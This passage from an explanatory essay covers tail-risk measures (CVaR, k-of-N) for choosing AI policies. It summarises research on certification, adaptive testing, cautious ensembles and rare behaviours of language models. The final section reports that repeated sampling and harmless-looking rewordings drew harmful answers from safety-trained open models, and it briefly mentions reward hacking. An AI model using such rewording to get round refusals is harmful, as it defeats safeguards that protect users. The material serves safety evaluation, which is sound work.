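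It also covers only the jury's score, not harm to people. That score is the median of three language-model judges' scores, minus a fifth of the gap between the highest and the lowest. The jury had a false-pass rate of 5.3% against the benchmarks' own failure labels, and every false pass can remove a bad answer from the tail. Paraphrasing a refusal also moved the jury's score by more than 20 points in 8.9% of cases, even though automatic checks found no change in meaning.

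The tests must also be independent. In a separate study on simulated robots, Shihab and colleagues used the simpler method in the third row of the table. Its bounds held for all candidates at once in 95.7% of trials when each test was a complete run, but in only 84% to 92% when they cut runs into consecutive pieces and counted each piece as a test. A developer who splits long conversations into separate test cases would risk the same error.

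### Counting the luck of the sample as part of the risk

A certificate concerns the policy that the developer chose. A company that repeats the selection many times, perhaps once for each product or each month, may care more about the risk of the whole selection procedure. In *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, Besbes and Rieger calculate CVaR over both the sample used to choose a policy and the outcome that followed.

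The paper's example is a retailer that sets its orders for thousands of products from last year's sales. If a product happened to have a slow year, the retailer orders too little and runs out in an ordinary week. The loss comes from an unlucky sample, not unusual demand. If the retailer pools its losses across all products and averages the worst 5%, many of those losses may have this cause.

Besbes and Rieger compare the pooled CVaR with the lowest CVaR available to someone who knows the true distribution. They split the difference, which they call regret, into two parts:

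regret = (average CVaR of the chosen options − lowest possible CVaR) + (pooled CVaR − average CVaR of the chosen options)

The part in the first brackets is the extra loss from choosing worse options because of limited data, and the other part is the *sample-risk premium*. If the company cared only about average losses, the premium would always be zero, because an average of averages is the overall average.

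The premium can be positive even if every choice is optimal. Take two options and η = 0.5. The safe option always loses 1. The risky one loses 2 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise, so the worst half of its outcomes is split equally between losses of 2 and 0. Both options therefore have a CVaR of 1, and either choice is optimal. Suppose the company looks at one past outcome and picks the safe option if the risky one would have lost 2. It will pick the safe option a quarter of the time. The table counts the outcomes in sixteenths.

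| | Loss of 2 | Loss of 1 | No loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 3 | 4 | 9 | 0.625 |
| Worst half of each option's outcomes | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Worst half of the pooled outcomes | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.25 |

Taking the worst half of each option separately leaves out half of the safe option's losses of 1 and includes some of the risky option's zeros. Pooling replaces two of those zeros with losses of 1, which raises CVaR to 1.25. The 0.25 premium accounts for all the regret.

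In their numerical examples, the procedure picks the option with the best CVaR on the sample, and the premium makes up 74–97% of regret. A high share doesn't always mean a large loss. In an inventory example, the share rises from 76% with 110 observations to 97% with 6,430, while the premium itself falls from 0.0074 to 0.0013, because the rest of the regret shrinks faster. For comparison, the best possible order averages a profit of 0.0125 in its worst tenth of outcomes.

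These examples involve choosing a quantity, such as how much to order, so the percentages don't transfer directly to a short list of policies. The premium also differs from the winner's curse, because both of its CVaRs are true values, so no overly optimistic estimate is involved. A developer who has already chosen one policy for a single release can ignore the premium, because users will face only that policy's risk. It matters to a team that automatically selects and deploys a new policy every week and judges itself by the worst weeks of the year.

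### Spending tests where the tail is uncertain

Most random tests produce ordinary runs, which reveal little about the tail. A developer who can restart the system from any chosen state can sample the uncertain steps directly, where a step is one action taken in one state. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide a fixed number of these samples among the possible steps.

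The method first runs a small pilot that samples every step equally often. It uses the pilot to build a rough model of the system and estimate each step's *tail influence*, which is how much the randomness in what happens next affects the final CVaR estimate. A step has little influence if its outcome is predictable, or if no outcome can lead to a run in the worst fraction η. The method then takes fresh samples of each step in proportion to its influence, with a minimum for every step, and uses only these for the final estimate.

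If step g has influence σ(g) and gets n(g) samples, the estimate's mean squared error is roughly the sum of σ(g)²/n(g) over all steps. Suppose two steps have influences of 1 and 3, and there are 100 samples to divide between them. An equal split gives an error of 1/50 + 9/50 = 0.2. Giving 25 samples to the first step and 75 to the second lowers the error by a fifth, to 1/25 + 9/75 = 0.16.

The savings were larger in simulations. On CliffWalking, a small grid world where an agent must avoid falling off a cliff, the method's mean squared error was 76% lower than that of complete runs with the same number of steps, and 41% lower than when the samples went to the steps the agent visited most. The method needed between a third and a half as many samples as complete runs to reach the same accuracy, and less than a third as many on an inventory problem.

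A small pilot can miss rare failures, and the method then takes too few samples from the steps that cause them. Bourigault and colleagues encountered this problem with language models that answered a multiple-choice question and then repeatedly reviewed the answer. For two of the six models, the method's error was 1.4 and 1.8 times that of sampling every step equally. They therefore developed an *anchored* version, which averages the influence-based shares with shares based on how often each step occurs. This reduced the error for both models to less than a tenth of that from equal sampling. On financial questions with six model calls per run, the anchored version's error with one model was 29–64% of the error from complete runs. With another model and three calls per run, complete runs were more accurate.

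Measuring tail influence also brings no benefit when failures are rarer than η. The policy that fails 0.5% of the time is an example. Every failure is already in its worst 1%, so CVaR depends only on the average score:

CVaR = (average − 0.99 × 100) / 0.01

Any allocation that is best for estimating the average is then also best for estimating CVaR, and the average is easier to learn from a pilot. The financial questions were mostly of this kind, and a version that used influence on the average did at least as well as the tail-based one.

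These experiments drew from recorded model responses, so they don't measure the cost of live calls. The method also needs a system that can restart from a chosen state, which rules out tests with human drivers. A related approach, *importance sampling*, draws whole scenarios from the tail more often than they occur and reduces their weight to compensate. This requires a rough estimate of where the tail is, and the tail moves when the policy changes. *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) addresses this by updating the policy and the sampling distribution together.

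Adaptive sampling gives a better estimate from the same number of tests, but the accuracy guarantees for tail-influence sampling hold only as the number of samples approaches infinity. StepCOPS and the distribution-free bound have guarantees for a fixed number of tests, provided the tests are independent and drawn from the target distribution. A developer can use adaptive sampling to compare candidates and find their weak points, then use a separate batch of ordinary random tests to certify a lower bound on the tail score.

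## How should the level of caution and the uncertainty distribution be chosen?

Confidence bounds and extra tests make a tail score more accurate, but the developer must first define the tail by choosing the fraction η of outcomes it includes and the probability of each possibility. In the running example, changing either choice can put any of the three policies first.

### Which policy wins at each level

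| η | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 10 | 40 | **48** |
| 0.144 | 29.1 | **49.2** | **49.2** |
| 0.2 | 41 | **55** | 50 |
| 0.3 | 59 | **62** | 58.3 |
| 0.353 | **64.4** | **64.4** | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | **73.4** | 68.8 | 65 |
| 1 | **84.2** | 74.4 | 70 |

Policy C has the highest CVaR when η is below about 14.4%, policy B when η is between 14.4% and 35.3%, and policy A when η is higher. Finding these ranges requires no new tests. For example, when η is between 10% and 20%, η times CVaR is 70η − 3 for B and 52η − 0.4 for C, and the two are equal at η = 2.6/18, or about 14.4%.

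A developer should report these ranges, not just the best policy at one level. Two colleagues who disagree about whether to use the worst fifth or the worst third can then see that B is the best policy at both levels. Near the edge of a range, the top two policies have almost the same CVaR but may fail in very different ways. For example, A and B tie at 35.3%, even though A gets 10 in case 10.

Expressing η as a number of events makes it easier to choose. For a service that handles a million requests a day, the worst 1% is 10,000 requests.

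Customary figures such as 95% are a poor guide to the level of caution. Gotoh and colleagues see no reason why a 95% confidence level, chosen without regard to the data or the objective, should lead to good decisions. They are discussing how large a set of alternative distributions to guard against, but the same doubt applies to η = 0.05. They suggest plotting each option's average against its sensitivity to errors in the probabilities. If the developer scores policies by a mixture of the average and CVaR, that sensitivity is the gap between a policy's average and its CVaR. At η = 0.2 the gap is 43.2 points for A, 19.4 for B and 20 for C. C can be ruled out because B has a higher average and a smaller gap. Choosing B over A lowers the average by 9.8 points and narrows the gap by 23.8.

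### What k adds once the ratio is fixed

In a k-of-N measure, the ratio k/N sets the level of caution, and k itself sets how sharp the cutoff is. With k = 1, A wins for N up to 3, B for N from 4 to 8, and C from 9 upwards. CVaR at the same ratios gives the same winners except at 1/3, where B replaces A, and at 1/7 and 1/8, where C replaces B. A measure with a small k is therefore less cautious than CVaR at the same ratio. If the developer raises k and N together at a ratio of 1/8, the winner eventually changes from B to C.

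A large k makes sense when the fraction itself matters, as in a promise to customers about the worst fifth of cases. If η only roughly expresses the desired caution, a small k has the advantage of still counting results just past the cutoff. The sharper cutoff of a large k also has a drawback in training, as seen with the 10-of-50 policy in Chen and Bowling's diabetes experiment. Mohammedalamen and colleagues leave the choice of k and N to the practitioner, since some applications need more caution than others.

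### The probabilities matter as much as the level

With η still at 0.2, the ranking can also change if one case's probability changes and the other nine share the rest equally. C overtakes B if the probability of case 9 rises from 10% to just over 13.3%, and A takes first place if the probability of case 10 falls from 10% to below 6.5%. Both shifts are about three and a half percentage points, and few developers could estimate the frequency of a rare condition that closely. These thresholds belong in the report next to the ranges for η.

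### A distribution learned from data

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, first posted in 2021 and published in a journal in October 2025, Mohammedalamen and colleagues tried to avoid specifying the distribution by hand. Their system learns rewards from familiar situations and must then act in unfamiliar ones without further feedback.

For the task of naming digits or asking for help, the uncertainty distribution came from disagreement among 2,000 neural networks about images of clothing. Each network was trained on 60,000 images, with a different random starting point and order of examples. Learning ran for 100 rounds, with 20 new networks in each.

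The system learned from training, without an explicit rule, that asking for help was safe. Asking for help had always given a reward of 0.25, whatever the image, and training tends to favour networks with small weights. So the networks learned to ignore the image when predicting this reward, and they still predicted about 0.25 for a picture of a boot. For every other action, at least some of the networks predicted a low reward.

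The 1-of-20 policy asked for help 89% of the time when Mohammedalamen and colleagues optimised it for each clothing image separately, but 29% of the time when they optimised one policy over all the images. For handwritten letters, the rate fell from 68% to 6%. When optimised for single letters, the policy mostly did not ask for help with those that resemble digits, such as o, s and l.

Caution also depended on the amount of training data. With 1% of the digit images and slightly noisy rewards, lowering k did not increase caution, because the networks had too little data to learn that the reward for help was steady. With 10% of the images, lowering k did increase caution, and the effect was stronger than with the full set.

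Two further tasks made the cautious choice less obvious. In one, no help was available, and higher digits brought larger rewards if correct and larger penalties if wrong. A correct 9 earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 1.22, while a correct 0 earned 1 and a wrong one lost 0.22. A blind guess had the same average reward for every digit. On clothing images, the more cautious policies tended to name low digits. In the other task, help was available only when a signal in the input was on. The cautious policies used help much more than the others when it was available and switched to low digits when it wasn't.

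The last experiment was a driving game on a small grid, with a two-lane road between two ditches. The car earned 1 for each space it moved forward, lost 2 for each space in a ditch, and lost twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. Its top speed was slightly too high for it to stop in time when an obstacle came into view. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. Mohammedalamen and colleagues then put obstacles on the road. Policies trained for the average almost always drove at full speed, while the more cautious ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds. Some of the networks had extended the collision penalty from the ditches to the road, and a policy that guards against the worst networks gives weight to those predictions.

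Training the 2,000 networks for this game took about 833 hours of processor time, but computing a policy from them took three minutes. Trying another k is therefore quick, while changing the distribution means training the ensemble again. The experiments cover uncertainty about rewards but not about how the world responds to actions. The method also stores a separate entry for every state, which rules out large problems.

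*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) later applied k-of-N to tasks where the agent may never observe the reward in some states. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers an action's score when an ensemble disagrees about it, to stop a program from exploiting errors in its reward. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) challenges the pessimistic approach by spreading a policy over the actions that are best under at least one plausible reward function. When a small language model learned mathematics from an ensemble of noisy judges, this method withstood the noise better than pessimistic training. But noisy marks on maths answers are a different problem from rare, severe failures, so the result doesn't settle which approach suits deployment.

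### When the probabilities are guesses

A few percentage points can change which policy wins, so a tail score may mean little when the probabilities of rare conditions are guesses. A developer can partly account for this doubt by choosing a smaller η. Suppose any case could be up to twice as probable as listed. The lowest CVaR that B could then have at η = 0.2 is its CVaR at η = 0.1 under the original probabilities. In general, allowing for probabilities up to c times those listed means replacing η with η/c. At η = 0.2, a developer who trusts the probabilities only to within a factor of 1.4 should choose C instead of B.

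Some scores also depend more on the probabilities than others. Gotoh and colleagues show that the gap between VaR and CVaR measures how sensitive CVaR is to bad cases becoming more likely. At η = 0.15, the gap is 41.3 for A, 20 for B and 2.7 for C. If any case's probability could be a tenth higher than listed, A's score could fall by 4.1 points, B's by 2 and C's by 0.3.

This kind of doubt should shrink as evidence comes in. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) proposes an agent that guards against a range of plausible worlds and narrows the range as it learns which one it is in. In the paper's worked example, the agent holds back until it is confident enough, then switches to the more efficient action. A developer who releases a policy in stages could likewise start with a low η and raise it as deployment data confirm the probabilities.

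### Conditions nobody listed

No choice of η protects against a condition missing from the list, as sycophancy was at OpenAI. One remedy is to reserve some probability for an unknown condition in which every policy scores 0. At η = 0.2, a reserve of 5% leaves B in first place, and a reserve above about 6.5% puts C first. But the reserve only makes the developer more cautious about the known conditions. Because it gives every policy the same score, it can't identify which one would cope best with an unforeseen condition.

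The learned ensemble does better here because each network predicts a reward even for situations nobody anticipated, such as an obstacle on the road. But it works only if some networks predict the danger. If all 2,000 had predicted that obstacles were harmless, no choice of k and N would have slowed the car down.

Other researchers rely on outside help instead. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) argues that an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own in fully general environments, and gives it mentors who step in less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also provides a mentor to consult. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) describes an algorithm that abstains outside a region it has reason to trust. Similarly, a deployed policy can hand unfamiliar inputs to a safe fallback or a human reviewer, a safeguard that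 no weighting of the known cases can replace.

### The scale of harm

CVaR is an average, so it depends on how much worse a 10 is than a 40. Multiplying every result by the same positive factor, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the ranking unchanged, but rescaling only part of the range can change it. If the developer decides that A's failure in case 10 should score 39 instead of 10, still just below B's worst result of 40, A's CVaR at η = 0.2 rises to 55.5 and A overtakes B. VaR would not change, because a percentile depends only on the order of the results.

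Mohammedalamen and colleagues ran into the same issue when they varied the reward for help. The table shows what the 1-of-20 policy did on single images of ordinary digits.

| Reward for help | Asked for help | Named the digit correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| 0.25 | 2.8% | 96.9% |
| 0.5 | 7.6% | 92.4% |

On unfamiliar images, the cautious policies asked for help less often at a reward of 0.1 and almost always at 0.5. According to the paper's text, accuracy on digits improved as the reward increased, but its figures show a decline. The reward changed how cautious the policies were, but their ranking by caution was the same at every reward.

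A developer has to choose a scale, such as SHARP's logarithm, but can easily check whether the winner depends on it. If the developer measures losses from 100 and takes their square roots or squares, B still wins at η = 0.2. C wins only with a transformation as extreme as fourth powers. The developer should also choose the scale before seeing the results, so that they can't pick one that favours a particular policy.

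### Paying for the tail, and some alternatives

Suppose a new policy, E, scores 49 in every case. At η = 0.1, its CVaR is one point higher than C's, but its average is 21 points lower. E has the highest CVaR of the four policies for any η below 13.3%, so a developer who looked only at the tail would choose it and give up much average performance for very little protection.

Caution doesn't always reduce performance this much. On the familiar digits, with a reward of 0.25 for asking for help, all of Mohammedalamen and colleagues' policies were between 96.9% and 99.4% accurate, because the networks agreed on those digits and there was little uncertainty to be cautious about. When choosing from a fixed list of policies, however, the developer has to weigh the lost performance directly. Here is how several rules treat the original three policies.

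| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst result | 10 | 40 | **48** |
| Smallest maximum regret | 60 | 32 | **22** |
| Highest mean of typical and worst result | 52.5 | 60 | **61.5** |
| Highest CVaR at η = 0.2 | 41 | **55** | 50 |
| Highest average, if CVaR at η = 0.2 is at least 45 | fails | **74.4** | 70 |
| Highest average | **84.2** | 74.4 | 70 |

*Minimax regret* compares each policy with the best available policy in the same case. A's largest regret is 60, in case 10, where it scores 10 and B scores 70. A case in which every policy fails can produce a tie when policies are compared by their worst results, but not under minimax regret, because it adds no regret. But the choice can depend on a policy that nobody picks. If the developer withdraws A for an unrelated reason, B's largest regret falls from 32 to 12 while C's stays at 22, and the choice switches from C to B. A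 policy's CVaR doesn't depend on which other policies are on the list.

The rule in the third row averages the result in a typical case (here, any of cases 1 to 6) and the worst result. Chen and Bowling object that such mixtures ignore the results in between and how likely the worst case is.

Setting a floor for the tail and then maximising the average is the most direct way to address the average performance lost to caution. It never selects E at η = 0.2, because B has both a better tail and a better average. It is also easy to see how the floor determines the choice. A is chosen if the floor is 41 or lower, B is chosen if it is above 41 and no higher than 55, and no policy qualifies above that. The developer still has to choose η and the floor, and a policy just under the floor is rejected outright, so small estimation errors can change the choice. Methods that certify a floor, such as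 StepCOPS, address these errors when the floor is set on a percentile.

### Two tails in a language model

With language models, the uncertainty distribution has to cover the prompts people will send. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often a model gives extremely long or repetitive answers. Their method, RareTrap, turns random points into prompts by picking the nearest tokens (words or pieces of words) in the internal representation of a separate language model, called the surrogate. The process works like this:

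1. Generate a set of prompts and rank them by how severe the tested model's answers are.
2. Keep a fixed share with the most severe answers.
3. Generate similar prompts whose answers are at least as severe as the cutoff.
4. Repeat until enough answers reach the target severity, then multiply the shares.

If two rounds each keep the worst tenth and 30% of the next set reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Eshra and colleagues obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations and tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

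The estimates varied substantially with the surrogate, because each surrogate produces a different distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore present them as a common measure for comparing models, not as predictions of how often the behaviour will occur in use. A tail score for a language model means little unless the developer also states which prompts it covers and the weight each one gets.

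RareTrap also makes each model pick its most likely next token every time, so a prompt always gets the same answer. Deployed models usually choose with some randomness, which creates a second tail, made up of rare answers to the same prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this tail by repeatedly sending the same 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

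| Model | One most-likely answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe on one answer per request, but not after 10,000.

CVaR can miss this second tail entirely if the developer first averages each prompt's score over answers. Suppose that, on any prompt, a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer, which scores 0, and otherwise scores 100. Every prompt then has an average score of 99, so CVaR over prompts is 99 at any η. If the developer instead treats each prompt-answer pair as a separate outcome, the worst 1% of outcomes all score 0, so CVaR at η = 0.01 is 0. The second calculation is the right one when a single harmful answer is enough to cause the damage.

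Sampling 10,000 answers per prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. This method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

They also found that the two tails interact. They had another language model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with one of the rewordings. A test set with one wording per request can therefore miss most of the risk, no matter how many answers the developer samples.
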